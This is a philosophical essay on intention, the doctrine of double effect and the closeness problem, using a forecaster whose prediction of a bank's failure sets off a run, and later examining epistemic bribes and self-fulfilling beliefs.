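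For the columnist, the extra push is more alarming wording. She predicts only that the bank will fail this week. Suppose she learns that depositors will ignore a sentence this plain, but will rush to withdraw their money if she adds that the people at the back of the queue will get nothing. The addition doesn't make the prediction more precise or give any evidence for it. If she includes it to make depositors withdraw their money, she intends the withdrawals.

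A columnist who wants only to be right may not need to do this before she publishes. If depositors are going to ignore her column, the bank will survive, and she can be right by predicting that it will. But suppose that her column predicting failure came out on Monday, that she can't take it back, and that by Tuesday there are still no queues at the bank. A frightening follow-up is now her only way to be right. Concern for the one person might stop the bystander from giving the extra push, but the columnist has no such concern for the bank or its depositors. She will write the follow-up unless she stops caring about a forecast as soon as it is published.

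So whether she would try again depends largely on whether she can still change her answer. A forecaster who can do nothing more after giving one answer will never be seen trying again, but that tells us very little about what she intended, since a terror bomber with a single bomb can't try again either.

The remaining mark of intention is that it rules out conflicting plans. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explains why desires differ in this respect. He can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both. It would be irrational to intend both, because intentions are parts of plans, and a plan can't help him coordinate his actions if he knows he can't carry it out.

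Kamm argues that the bystander can turn the trolley and then, without inconsistency, try to push the one person out of its way. If the rescue fails, the trolley hits him and the five live. If it succeeds, the five die, but they had some chance of survival and are no worse off than if the bystander had done nothing. A bystander who plans to rescue the one person can hardly also intend that the trolley hit him.

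The columnist can't reason this way. Suppose a radio station invites her to calm the depositors after her column has appeared. If she succeeds, her forecast will be wrong, and she *is* worse off than she might have been, because she could have predicted that the bank would survive and been right. Kamm's reasoning relies on the bystander having no other way to save the five, but the columnist had another way to be right, so she will decline the invitation.

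I doubt that would be a fair conclusion to rest much on, however, if it were the only evidence.

Anything that would stop the run conflicts with her aim of being right, whether or not she also intends the run. Turning down the radio station therefore shows only that she knows the accuracy of her forecast depends on the withdrawals, which is already premise 2.

### Dividing one aim into two

One of Liao's two main objections to Kamm's treatment of Loop concerns how she divides up the bystander's aims. In the Party case, having fun and avoiding a mess are different things, and it makes sense to want the fun and treat the mess as a problem to deal with. But it is implausible that the bystander's aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, because being hit from behind would kill them just as surely. On any plausible view, the bystander wants the trolley not to hit the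 five at all, and the trolley's hitting the one is what keeps it from hitting them.

Alexander Pruss (2022) agrees, pointing out in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* that there is nothing particularly bad about being hit from the front. He adds that Loop doesn't really contain a second problem for the one person to solve. As long as that person is on the track, the five are never in danger from behind. A bystander who hadn't noticed the person might worry about that danger, but would then realize it didn't exist on seeing them.

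This objection is stronger against the forecaster than against the bystander. The attempt to treat the forecast as a Party case depended on the forecaster having a separate aim of giving an answer, with accuracy as a further concern. But this forecaster wants only to be right. One could at least describe what the bystander does to the trolley as removing a threat, even if another threat replaces it at once. A forecast that a sound bank will fail achieves nothing the forecaster wants until depositors start to withdraw.

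Otsuka suggests checking this by leaving out the disputed effect and seeing what the agent has achieved without it. In Loop, if one ignores that the trolley will hit the one, turning it does not even reduce the danger to the five. In a case that Kamm mentions in *Failures of Just War Theory*, bombers destroy a munitions plant and kill some children, and the plant stays closed because the children's parents are too grief-stricken to rebuild it immediately. If one ignores the deaths, the bombers have still destroyed the plant. Kamm thinks that deaths which only sustain a good result are morally different from deaths which produce it.

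| Case | What the agent wants | Effect it depends on | What the agent achieves without that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Fun | Friends feel indebted and clean up | Fun, followed by a mess |
| Munitions plant | To keep the plant closed | Grieving parents don't rebuild it | A plant that is closed for a while |
| Loop | To save the five | The trolley hits the one | Nothing, because the five die anyway |
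| Forecast about a sound bank | To be right | Depositors withdraw their money | Nothing, because the forecast is wrong |

Kamm's distinction could apply to a forecaster with another aim. Suppose a columnist discovers that a bank misled its customers, and thinks they ought to know. Her editor will print the story only with a prediction, and she is afraid of looking foolish if nothing happens. Then she realises that the story will start a run, which will make the prediction come true. She publishes partly because there will be a run, but she publishes in order to inform the customers, and she would have informed them even if the prediction had turned out wrong. Her case is much closer to the Party case, but she is not someone who wants only to be right.

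### The guest with the nut allergy

Liao's other objection is that it is too demanding to require someone who intends an effect to look for means to it and try again if the first attempt fails. In his Mortal Enemy case, an enemy at a party asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that they contain something he is deathly allergic to. You had no plan to kill him and don't look for ways to do it, but you notice that being polite will also kill him, and you pass the tray. You plainly intend to kill him. In a second version, you would not try anything else if he decided not to eat the nuts, but you still intend to kill him when you pass them.

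These cases make it harder to defend the forecaster that can only answer yes or no. It didn't look for a way to start a run, and it won't do anything more if the run doesn't happen, but the same is true of the person with the tray.

Someone can intend a means, as well as an end, without searching or trying again. The cases so far may show this only for an end, because you want your enemy dead, whereas the forecaster doesn't care what happens to the bank. But suppose the guest is a rich uncle you rather like, and you pass him the nuts because you will inherit his house. You would be just as pleased if he gave you the house and lived to be a hundred. You still intend his death, now as a means, and you still haven't looked for other ways to cause it. So the objection is about as strong against the forecaster as it is in Loop.

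Liao also doubts that Kamm's distinction matters morally, even where it applies. In his example, you invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant. You want to have a good time together, but you wouldn't go if you had to pay, and you expect your friend to be so pleased by the invitation that he insists on paying. You may not have invited him *in order that* he pay, but it still looks as if you are taking advantage of him, and Liao thinks it would be more respectful to be open about the arrangement.

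The same point applies to forecasts because the restaurant plan, like the forecast, depends on someone else's predictable reaction. Even if Kamm were right that the forecaster acts only because depositors will withdraw, and not in order that they withdraw, the forecaster would still be choosing answers based on how people will respond to them. The forecaster would therefore still have an incentive to prefer an answer that people will make come true.

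The collapse argument therefore fails as a general proof, because premise 3 has exceptions. But in all the exceptions, the agent has some other reason to act, such as the dessert or the fun of the party. A forecaster who chooses an answer only for its accuracy has no other reason. If the forecaster also knows that the answer will be accurate only because people act on it, it is hard to see how the forecaster could avoid intending at least something about what those people do.

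### How far to trust intuitions about these cases

Much of this debate relies on people's immediate judgements about examples, and experiments suggest that some of these judgements are unreliable. According to figures Otsuka cites from Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, about 90% of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley in the ordinary case, and about 90% thought it impermissible to push someone off a bridge to stop it. They split roughly 50–50 on a case modelled on Loop. Most of the moral philosophers whose views Otsuka knew agreed with Thomson that turning the trolley in that case was permissible.

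People's judgements about Loop also depend on what they have just read. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Putting the Trolley in Order*. According to *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, people rated turning the trolley in Loop as less permissible if they had first read about pushing someone than if they had first read about the ordinary switch. Liao and colleagues conclude that this undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence.

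Even Thomson changed her view of the trolley case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2008 she thought it would be wrong for a bystander to turn the trolley, even in the ordinary case.

These findings weaken arguments that start from the judgement that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible and infer that the bystander does not intend the hit. Someone could similarly argue that publishing an honest forecast is not wrong, so forecasters can't be using people's reactions as a means. That would be a poor argument even if everyone agreed about the forecast, because using people's reactions is often harmless. The findings weaken Liao's point about dividing up aims much less, because it doesn't depend on whether turning the trolley is permissible.

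Judgements about intention raise a separate problem. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

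Eighty-two percent of those who read about harm said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and knowingly moves soldiers into the line of fire (77% said he did so intentionally) or out of it (30%). Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

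Those were small groups of people who happened to be in a park, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, found the same result when they presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was even wider, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and only 7.5% calling the help intentional.

The chairman's attitude to the environment seems the same in both stories, and his profits don't depend on what happens to it. So people who call the harm intentional can't all be saying that he used it as a means. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are mistaken. One possibility is that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman had argued for this nearly twenty years earlier, with an example about video games.

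In Bratman's example, a player plays two linked games at once, one with each hand, and aims at a target in each. The player knows that it is impossible to hit both targets, but trying for both gives a better chance of hitting one. Suppose the player skilfully hits the first target. The player seems to have hit it intentionally. But if the player had intended to hit it, the player would also have intended to hit the second, since the two attempts were exactly alike, and intending both would be irrational. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it, as long as they intend something.

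If Knobe's pattern extends to forecasts, most people will say that a forecaster who predicted the bank's failure and didn't care about the bank caused the failure intentionally. Far fewer will say that a forecaster who predicted survival saved the bank intentionally, even if both had the same reason for their answers. A survey only about the bank's failure would therefore mostly measure how much people disapprove of causing a bank to fail.

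## What exactly the predictor needs to happen

If a trusted forecaster predicts that a sound bank will fail this week, at least five things follow:

1. Depositors withdraw their money.
2. The bank fails.
3. An official adds the bank to a public list of failed banks.
4. The list matches the forecaster's answer.
5. Savers lose money.

A forecaster who wants only to be right need not intend all of these effects. A rough way to sort them is the Counterfactual Test, which Kamm criticised. It involves imagining an effect away and checking whether the forecast would still be right. The forecast would be wrong without the withdrawals, and also if the central bank lent the bank enough to pay everyone who came. But if the bank failed and the government then repaid every saver in full, the forecast would be just as accurate, so by this test the forecaster need not intend that savers lose money.

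*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) similarly contrasts a tram driver with a judge. The driver of a runaway tram steers away from five men and towards one. If that man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't jump off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge wants to calm a mob by hanging an innocent man. He needs the man dead, so if the hanging fails he has to kill him some other way. The forecaster needs the withdrawals, as the judge needs the death, but doesn't need the savers to lose money, just as the driver doesn't need the man in the tunnel to die.

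The bank's failure is harder to classify as a means or a side effect. A forecaster whose reward depends on the list may not need the bank to fail, as long as the bank's name appears on it.

### Victims who only have to seem dead

Philosophers run into the same difficulty with killing. Foot imagines cave explorers who let a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the entrance while flood water rises behind him, and the others can escape only by blasting him out with dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that his death was a mere side effect because they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". One could count anything very close to what people literally aim at as part of their aim, but she saw that it would then be hard to say how close is close enough.

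Bennett gave the terror bomber a similar excuse. As Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain in *Quinn on Double Effect*, he argued that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, it would not harm his plan. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that the plan could also work if the civilians survived by hiding in deep shelters, as long as the enemy government didn't find out.

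Almost anyone who kills can use this excuse, because very few plans strictly require somebody to be dead. McMahan argues that if people intend only what they think is minimally necessary for their ends, double effect will rule out hardly any killings. Its defenders therefore need a criterion for which effects are too close to an intended means to be incidental. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) describes how hard it is to find one.

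FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, thinks there is a simpler reply to Bennett's bomber example. The bomber wants the civilians to seem dead, and he makes them seem dead by killing them. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, makes the same point, noting that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs but chose to kill people. The deaths are therefore a means, even if the bomber regrets them.

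This reply also reveals a weakness in sorting effects by imagining them away. FitzPatrick's bomber would be just as happy if the blast miraculously only knocked people out, but he can't make that happen, and he is relying on the bombs to kill. Kamm's Party case suggested that people can fail to intend an effect even though they would have called off their plans without it. The bomber's case suggests that they can also intend an effect they would happily have done without. Whether they intend it depends on whether they are relying on it to get what they want. The forecaster isn't relying on anyone to lose money, so the savers' losses still look like a side effect.

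### Points for a name on a list

Suppose that a forecasting tournament awards points by comparing answers with the official list of failed banks. A contestant who wants only points could make the same excuse as Bennett's bomber. She could say that she never needed the bank she named to fail, only to appear on the list, and that she would have earned the same points if a clerk had listed it by mistake.

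But she expects the bank's name to appear on the list because officials will find that the bank has failed, not because a clerk will make an error. She expects the bank to fail because depositors will withdraw their money. She is relying on both the withdrawals and the failure to get her points, so she intends them. The same is true of a machine that chooses its answers to match the list, if it works out how the bank's name will get there.

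FitzPatrick considers a subtler excuse for the bomber, who might say that his means was only to hit the civilians hard enough to make them look dead, and that their actual deaths were something extra. Similarly, the contestant might say that she intended only to put the bank into whatever condition the officials look for. How much this helps her depends on what that condition is. If the officials check the accounts and list a bank only when it can't pay what it owes, the condition is failure itself. If they list any bank that stays closed for a day, she needs only for the bank to close, which can happen without it failing, for example when its computers are down.

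Delaney discusses a case, devised by the philosopher Mark Johnston, in which the deaths really don't help achieve the attackers' goal. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see the outside world only through screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The enemy will surrender if the screens show explosions. So the other side bombs some small towns, and the enemy surrenders because of the explosions, without learning anything about the deaths. FitzPatrick's simple reply doesn't work here, because the attackers don't use the deaths to produce what appears on the screens.

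The list of failed banks could work like those screens. Suppose the officials rely on news photographs and list any bank with a queue around the block. The queue causes both the listing and the withdrawals that break the bank, but the bank's failure plays no part in the listing. The contestant still needs depositors to queue, but she no longer needs the bank to fail.

Fischer and colleagues go further with a bomber who fools the enemy leaders with an optical illusion. His plane produces the illusion as it turns towards the city, before any bomb has fallen, but by then an automatic process has made the bombing unstoppable. The equivalent for the contestant would be a lazy official who lists a bank as failed as soon as a trusted forecaster predicts its failure. The contestant would have her points before any depositor heard the news, so the entire run would be a side effect.

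Two contestants could therefore publish the same forecast and set off the same run, yet intend different things because different officials keep the list. To find out what a contestant intends, one would have to know how she thinks the list gets made, in addition to seeing the forecast and the queues.

### What being right consists in

A forecaster who wants to be right, and doesn't care about any list, can't use Bennett's excuse. The civilians could seem dead without being dead, but the forecast "the bank will fail" can't be accurate if the bank survives. This forecaster doesn't need the list, since the forecast would still have been right if the official had lost the file.

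Once the forecast is out, its accuracy consists in the bank's failing, just as winning a race consists in crossing the line before anyone else. The failure does not cause the forecast to be accurate. A cause and its effect are separate, so something can prevent the effect after the cause has occurred. Somebody might pull the man off the side track after the trolley has turned towards him, and a clerk might mistype the name of a bank that has failed. But if the bank fails as forecast, nothing can prevent the forecast from being accurate.

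This makes "means" a slightly awkward word for the failure. Delaney describes a standard test for whether part of a plan is a means, which is to ask whether it helps to cause the end. The withdrawals do, because they cause the bank to fail. The failure doesn't cause the accuracy, so by this standard it isn't a means. But it would be much stranger to call the failure a side effect, because it is part of the forecaster's end. Similarly, it would make no sense for a runner to say that she had intended only to win and that crossing the line first was a side effect.

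Forecasters don't always intend what they predict. Part of having the tallest house in the street is that the other houses are shorter, but someone who builds a tall house among bungalows only counts on the bungalows to stay as they are, just as an astronomer who predicts a comet only counts on it to appear. A forecaster whose prediction makes a bank fail is more like someone who gets the tallest house by demolishing the taller one next door, because the bank would have survived without the forecast.

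Even a very strict account of intention supports this. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, holds that people intend only their end and the means they consider necessary in their plan for achieving it. Everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain to happen and causally inseparable from what they intend. In her example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades intends his body to absorb the shrapnel, but doesn't intend to die. By the same standard, the forecaster intends the bank's failure as part of being right, and the withdrawals as the way to cause it, but doesn't intend the savers' losses.

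So the closeness problem affects how much of the resulting harm this forecaster intends, but not whether the forecaster intends the run. The strict account may count too little of that harm as intended. Shelly Kagan, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines that somebody else shoves the soldier on to the grenade. Most people would say that the person who shoved him intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others. Moschella's account seems to imply that this person, too, might intend only for a body to absorb the shrapnel.

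Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows, and acts that are wrong to intend to a target. He describes one strategy for dealing with closeness as broadening the arrows so that they hit the target more easily. FitzPatrick and Delaney both use this strategy, in different ways.

### The last thirty million dollars

FitzPatrick proposes that an effect is too close to an intended means to be merely foreseen when the means *constitutes* the effect, but not when the means only causes it. Turning the trolley causes a death on the side track, but the turning and the death are different things, so a person can intend the turning and only foresee the death. In the potholers' case, the fat man's being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed. FitzPatrick thinks the potholers can't aim at one without the other, just as an archer can't aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

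In the running example, the bank can quickly raise only $70 million of the $100 million it owes. Once depositors have withdrawn that $70 million, it has nothing left to pay the remaining $30 million. The bank's failure is its inability to pay that remainder, not a cause of it in the way that turning the trolley causes a death. So on FitzPatrick's account, a forecaster who understands this and intends the bank to fail also intends some depositors to go unpaid.

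Savers who go unpaid don't necessarily lose money, because an insurance fund might refund them. FitzPatrick makes an exception that applies here. Suppose a university rule makes any student with an F ineligible for financial aid. Having an F then constitutes being ineligible, but a professor who thinks the rule unfair can give a student a deserved F without intending him to lose his aid. FitzPatrick explains that the connection depends on a convention that other people made and enforce, so the professor can say that the rest is their doing and that he would prevent it if he could. Who finally bears the $30 million loss also depends on other people, such as legislators, insurers and courts. The forecaster can therefore foresee that savers will end up poorer without intending it, although a forecaster who cares nothing about savers can't add that he would prevent it if he could.

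This exception doesn't help the tournament contestant. A name on the list earns her points only by convention, but she published her forecast to get those points, whereas the professor has no use for the effect he disowns.

FitzPatrick also holds that harm can be unintended when it comes later as a separate event. Someone who cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him and escape may foresee, but not intend, that he will bleed to death on Tuesday. Similarly, if a saver goes unpaid this week and can't afford the rent in spring, the missed rent is a separate event that doesn't help make the forecast accurate.

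FitzPatrick admits that there will be borderline cases, such as wounds that kill within minutes, but thinks the distinction survives them, just as dusk doesn't stop anyone telling day from night. A more serious worry is that appealing to closeness may make too many effects count as intended. McMahan describes someone who can fend off a murderer only by using a flame-thrower at close range. He finds it plausible that this person need not intend to kill, and followers of Aquinas agree. But if making civilians seem dead by bombing them is too close to killing them, then incapacitating a man by setting him on fire is probably too close to killing him. Similarly, if a bank's "failing" and "leaving depositors unpaid" are too close to separate, a regulator who deliberately closes a fraudulent bank to protect the public also intends that its depositors go unpaid, even if she is trying to get them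 a refund.

### Effects that feel inseparable

Delaney relies on "felt closeness", which he traces to Foot and Wilfrid Sellars, rather than on a test like FitzPatrick's. On this view, the ordinary concept of intention doesn't let people separate some effects cleanly, whatever one thinks of double effect. An intention to explode nuclear weapons over towns might include an intention to kill the people in them. Or there might be two intentions, and no rational person could have one without the other. Either way, Delaney can say that the attackers in Johnston's case intend the deaths, although the deaths don't help cause the enemy's surrender.

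Delaney and FitzPatrick would probably agree about most of the effects of the bank forecast. They may disagree about the case where officials compile the list from photographs of queues. The queue causes the bank's failure but doesn't constitute it, so on FitzPatrick's account the contestant can intend the queue without intending the failure. Delaney could say that a run on a bank and the bank's collapse feel too close to separate. I think they feel less close than a nuclear explosion and the deaths beneath it, because banks sometimes survive runs. But that is a judgement, and Delaney admits that he can't replace such judgements with anything more precise, which is why he endorses closeness only with reservations.

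He is wary of "backsolving", which is deciding first whether an act was permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to fit. Yet he describes the effects that closeness makes part of an intention as "significant and regrettable". If an effect had to be regrettable to count, then a forecaster who predicted failure would intend that some depositors go unpaid, but one who predicted survival would not intend that everyone gets paid. That would build the Knobe effect into the theory. To find out what a predictor intends, it is better to leave out "regrettable" and ask only whether the effects are inseparable.

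### Using people and harming them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the question of closeness by focusing on whether the agent intends to involve the victims. He thinks it is especially hard to justify harming people by deliberately involving them in something to further one's purpose through their involvement. He calls this direct agency, and the harm itself doesn't have to be useful or intended. Harmful agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or if the involvement isn't what harms them. The terror bomber clearly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and that is what kills them, so his agency is direct whether or not he needed them dead. Quinn thinks such an agent offensively presumes that other people are available for his purposes.

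This fits the forecaster only in part. Depositors are involved in a run, their involvement makes the forecast accurate, and savers get hurt, but the people who are useful to the forecaster are mostly not the ones who get hurt. The depositors who withdraw the first $70 million make the bank fail, and they get all their money. The unpaid $30 million belongs to people who arrived too late or never came. A saver who is away fishing all week and hasn't heard the forecast loses her money without having been any use to the forecaster. Someone who joins the back of the queue may be useful, because long queues frighten others, but he would have lost just as much by staying at home.

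FitzPatrick's defence of Quinn makes this problem worse. Bennett had objected that, on Quinn's view, doctors who quarantine infectious patients, knowing that they will become incurable before protective masks arrive, would count as direct agents. FitzPatrick replies that the disease, not the quarantine, kills the patients. Similarly, joining the queue is not what costs the latecomer his savings. So no individual depositor seems to be harmed by being used. The forecast counts as harmful direct agency only if we treat the depositors as a group that the forecaster involves in a run and that loses $30 million as a result.

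Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn doesn't escape the closeness problem. In one of their examples, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary on a date, so he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. Jack foresees that one of the drunk drivers racing nearby will kill Sam. Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency, because Sam's departure serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death. But Jack seems more like the tactical bomber, because he only needs Sam to be somewhere else. The definition could be changed to require that the harm come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful. But then Bennett's bomber would again not count as a direct agent, because he only needed the civilians to seem dead, and they were harmed by actually dying.

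They also point out that Quinn's classification can depend on luck. In one case, people send the unsuspecting Mary to carry a bomb away from some valuable books, and it kills her. In another, they send her to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away instead, and is killed. The harm comes from direct agency in the first case but from indirect agency in the second, because she didn't do what they intended. It is hard to believe that her mistake makes their conduct easier to justify. Similarly, if depositors misread a forecast and rushed to withdraw money from the wrong bank, the forecaster would still have intended to use them.

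Quinn's principle applies only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan objects with two cases in which you ask your wealthy uncle to run out into a storm and close your car windows, and lightning kills him. In the first, you ignored a one-in-a-million risk. In the second, you hoped lightning would kill him so that you would inherit his fortune. Asking someone to close a window doesn't violate his rights, so Quinn's principle can't explain why your intention in the second case makes what you did so much worse. Publishing an honest forecast doesn't normally violate anyone's rights either, so the principle wouldn't apply to a columnist who published one hoping to cause a run, even if she was plainly using her readers.

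The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Nelkin and Rickless's *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) alongside Quinn on direct agency, and refers readers to Nelkin and Rickless's 2015 survey of proposed solutions to the closeness problem. Nelkin and Rickless argued in the survey that these solutions fall short, and Stuchlik replied in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). Lee argues in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025) that the strongest version of the problem, a dilemma, is still unsolved.

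The disagreement is narrower in the forecaster's case than this history suggests. In the table, the forecaster is a tournament contestant who wants points, and officials list a bank only if it can't pay what it owes. The table separates the savers' losses into not being paid and the hardship that may come later.

| Effect | Moschella | FitzPatrick | Delaney | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors withdraw their money | Intended | Intended | Intended | These people are used but get paid |
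| The bank fails | Intended | Intended | Intended | No need to decide |
| The bank goes on the list, which then matches the answer | Intended | Intended | Intended | No need to decide |
| Some depositors go unpaid | Side effect | Intended | Probably intended | Harmful direct agency only if depositors count as a group |
| A saver can't pay the rent in spring | Side effect | Side effect | Probably a side effect | As for going unpaid |

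The first three rows don't depend on closeness, because the contestant is relying on each of those effects. The views differ mainly about the depositors who go unpaid. She doesn't need them to go unpaid, but that harm is hard to separate from the bank's failure. If she had predicted that the bank would survive, the same reasoning would show that she intended depositors to leave their money in the bank, and there would be no victims for Quinn's principle to cover.

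### Depositors who make up their own minds

Every withdrawal is somebody's free choice. Moschella thinks that what people intend is completely within their control, while the effects of their actions also depend on the free choices of others. Even so, a person may be able to intend another's choice, because intending something may not require control over it. The nephew has no control over lightning, but McMahan thinks that if it strikes as the nephew hoped, his intention has been fulfilled, however improbably.

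Foot discusses merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and imagines unemployed gravediggers selling the same oil to create orders for graves. Both groups need customers to choose to buy the oil, but only the gravediggers need them to cook with it and die. Foot counts both as murderers and says that only the gravediggers directly intend the deaths. The deaths are just as much a part of the gravediggers' plan even though they depend on the customers' choices. Unlike these customers, depositors may know exactly what they are doing, which could make them partly responsible for the run, but the forecaster still relies on them just as much.

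The forecaster need not have any particular person in mind. Breaking the bank takes $70 million in withdrawals, no matter who makes them. McMahan notes that a terror bomber can intend to bomb civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, if he doesn't know they are among them. But a plan can be described only so abstractly. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man accepts money to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He then argues that he intended to kill only a mammal. A forecaster would be making much the same defence by claiming to have intended only that money leave the bank, not that people withdraw it.

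The depositors' freedom does limit what closeness can do. Publishing a forecast can't constitute a withdrawal, because a depositor still has to decide to make one. So FitzPatrick's account doesn't imply that a regulator who has to publish a formula's result intends the run she knows will follow.

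## Fitting the answer to the world or the world to the answer

A forecaster who publishes "the bank will fail" in order to be right seems to be relying on depositors to make it true. Someone could reply that this forecaster was not aiming at accuracy, because aiming at accuracy means finding out how things are and answering accordingly, not causing a bank to fail so that the prediction comes true. If so, a predictor that properly aimed at accuracy would never use people's reactions as a means of being right.

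### The shopping list and the detective's record

The best-known version of this thought comes from Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose butter is on both lists, but the man has put margarine in his basket. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing his list. The detective has made a mistake in her record, so she should correct the record.

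Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief, like the record, succeeds by matching the world, while a desire, like the list, succeeds when someone changes the world to match it. Aristotle had already made the point about truth in a passage that *Truth and Freedom* quotes, saying that our thinking you are white does not make you white.

Suppose a detective has written "margarine" and then sees that the man has picked up butter. Instead of crossing out the word, she swaps the packets while he isn't looking. Her record is now accurate, but she has treated it as a shopping list by changing the groceries to match it. A forecaster who makes a bank fail in order to be right seems to be doing much the same thing.

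The detective has a mismatch to deal with, whereas the forecaster knows in advance that either answer will match. Roth (2026) observes in *You should believe and desire what would be best* that when a belief is false and the facts don't depend on it, the belief is what needs adjusting. When the facts do depend on the belief, there is often no way to adjust just one of them. So the forecaster's attitude may show only if something goes wrong. If she predicted failure on Monday and there are no queues by Tuesday, she can print a correction, which treats the forecast as a record, or a frightening follow-up, which treats it as a list.

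### Ten children in a summerhouse

Some philosophers have tried to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy, so they have had to decide whether pursuing accuracy includes this sort of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that they use the theory of rational choice to compare the states of belief a person might be in, instead of actions. These states usually consist of credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

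Hilary Greaves devised a case called Imps to challenge this project. In Konek and Levinstein's version (*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, 2017), Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out.

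If Emily believes her eyes, then x is 1 and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which is bound to be half a unit from the truth. But if she could persuade herself that there was no child in front of her, all ten would certainly come out, and she could be certain of it. In this trade, which Greaves calls an epistemic bribe, she would be completely wrong about one child and exactly right about the other ten.

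The size of the bribe depends on how one measures error. Konek and Levinstein use the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence that equals the chance p of an event has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). So if Emily matches her other credences to the chances, her expected total error is:

(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

| Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected total error |
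|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Believing her eyes is therefore the worst thing Emily can do for her overall accuracy. (With n children in the summerhouse, her total error is n/4 if she believes her eyes and still 1 if she takes the bribe, so the bribe reduces her total error only if n is more than four.) Other measures of error may need a bigger bribe, but Konek and Levinstein accept that one could construct a case like this for any of them. Greaves thinks any plausible theory based on accuracy will recommend taking the bribe, although it seems plainly irrational to deny that there is a child in front of you.

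### Judging beliefs by fit and acts by effects

Konek and Levinstein reply by distinguishing a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They evaluate the state by how well it fits the world and the act, like any other act, by what it causes.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She still has conclusive evidence of a child in front of her, so she ought to recognise that certainty about all eleven children would fit the world better than her current state. But if she moved to that state, the other ten children would become less likely to come out, and she would be less accurate. For somebody who cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe was a good act that led to an irrational state. Konek and Levinstein think that the rationality of belief depends only on how we evaluate the state, not the act.

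They illustrate this with God's belief that there is light. If God believes this while it is still dark, the belief is false and has no value as a belief, even if it is about to cause the light. Once there is light, the belief is valuable because it is true, and having caused the light adds nothing to that value.

On this account, influence never counts in favour of a belief, but self-fulfilling beliefs can still be rational. In another of Greaves's cases, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of succeeding equals his confidence that he will. Any credence he has matches that chance, so Konek and Levinstein count every credence from 0 to 1 as rational. If they judged the act of adopting a credence x by its expected squared error, x(1 − x), the best credences would be 0 and 1.

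The bank case is more like Leap than Imps. Once the newspaper has printed the forecast that the bank will fail, the belief that it will fail fits the world, and the opposite belief would have fitted just as well if the newspaper had printed the opposite forecast. So the requirement that beliefs fit the world doesn't count against either forecaster's belief.

### What justifies ignoring the effects

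Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that accuracy cannot justify the rules that ignore a belief's effects. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. You start with a credence of 0.5. The usual rules for responding to evidence allow you to stay there, even though 0.5 is certain to be inaccurate and either 0 or 1 would be exactly right.

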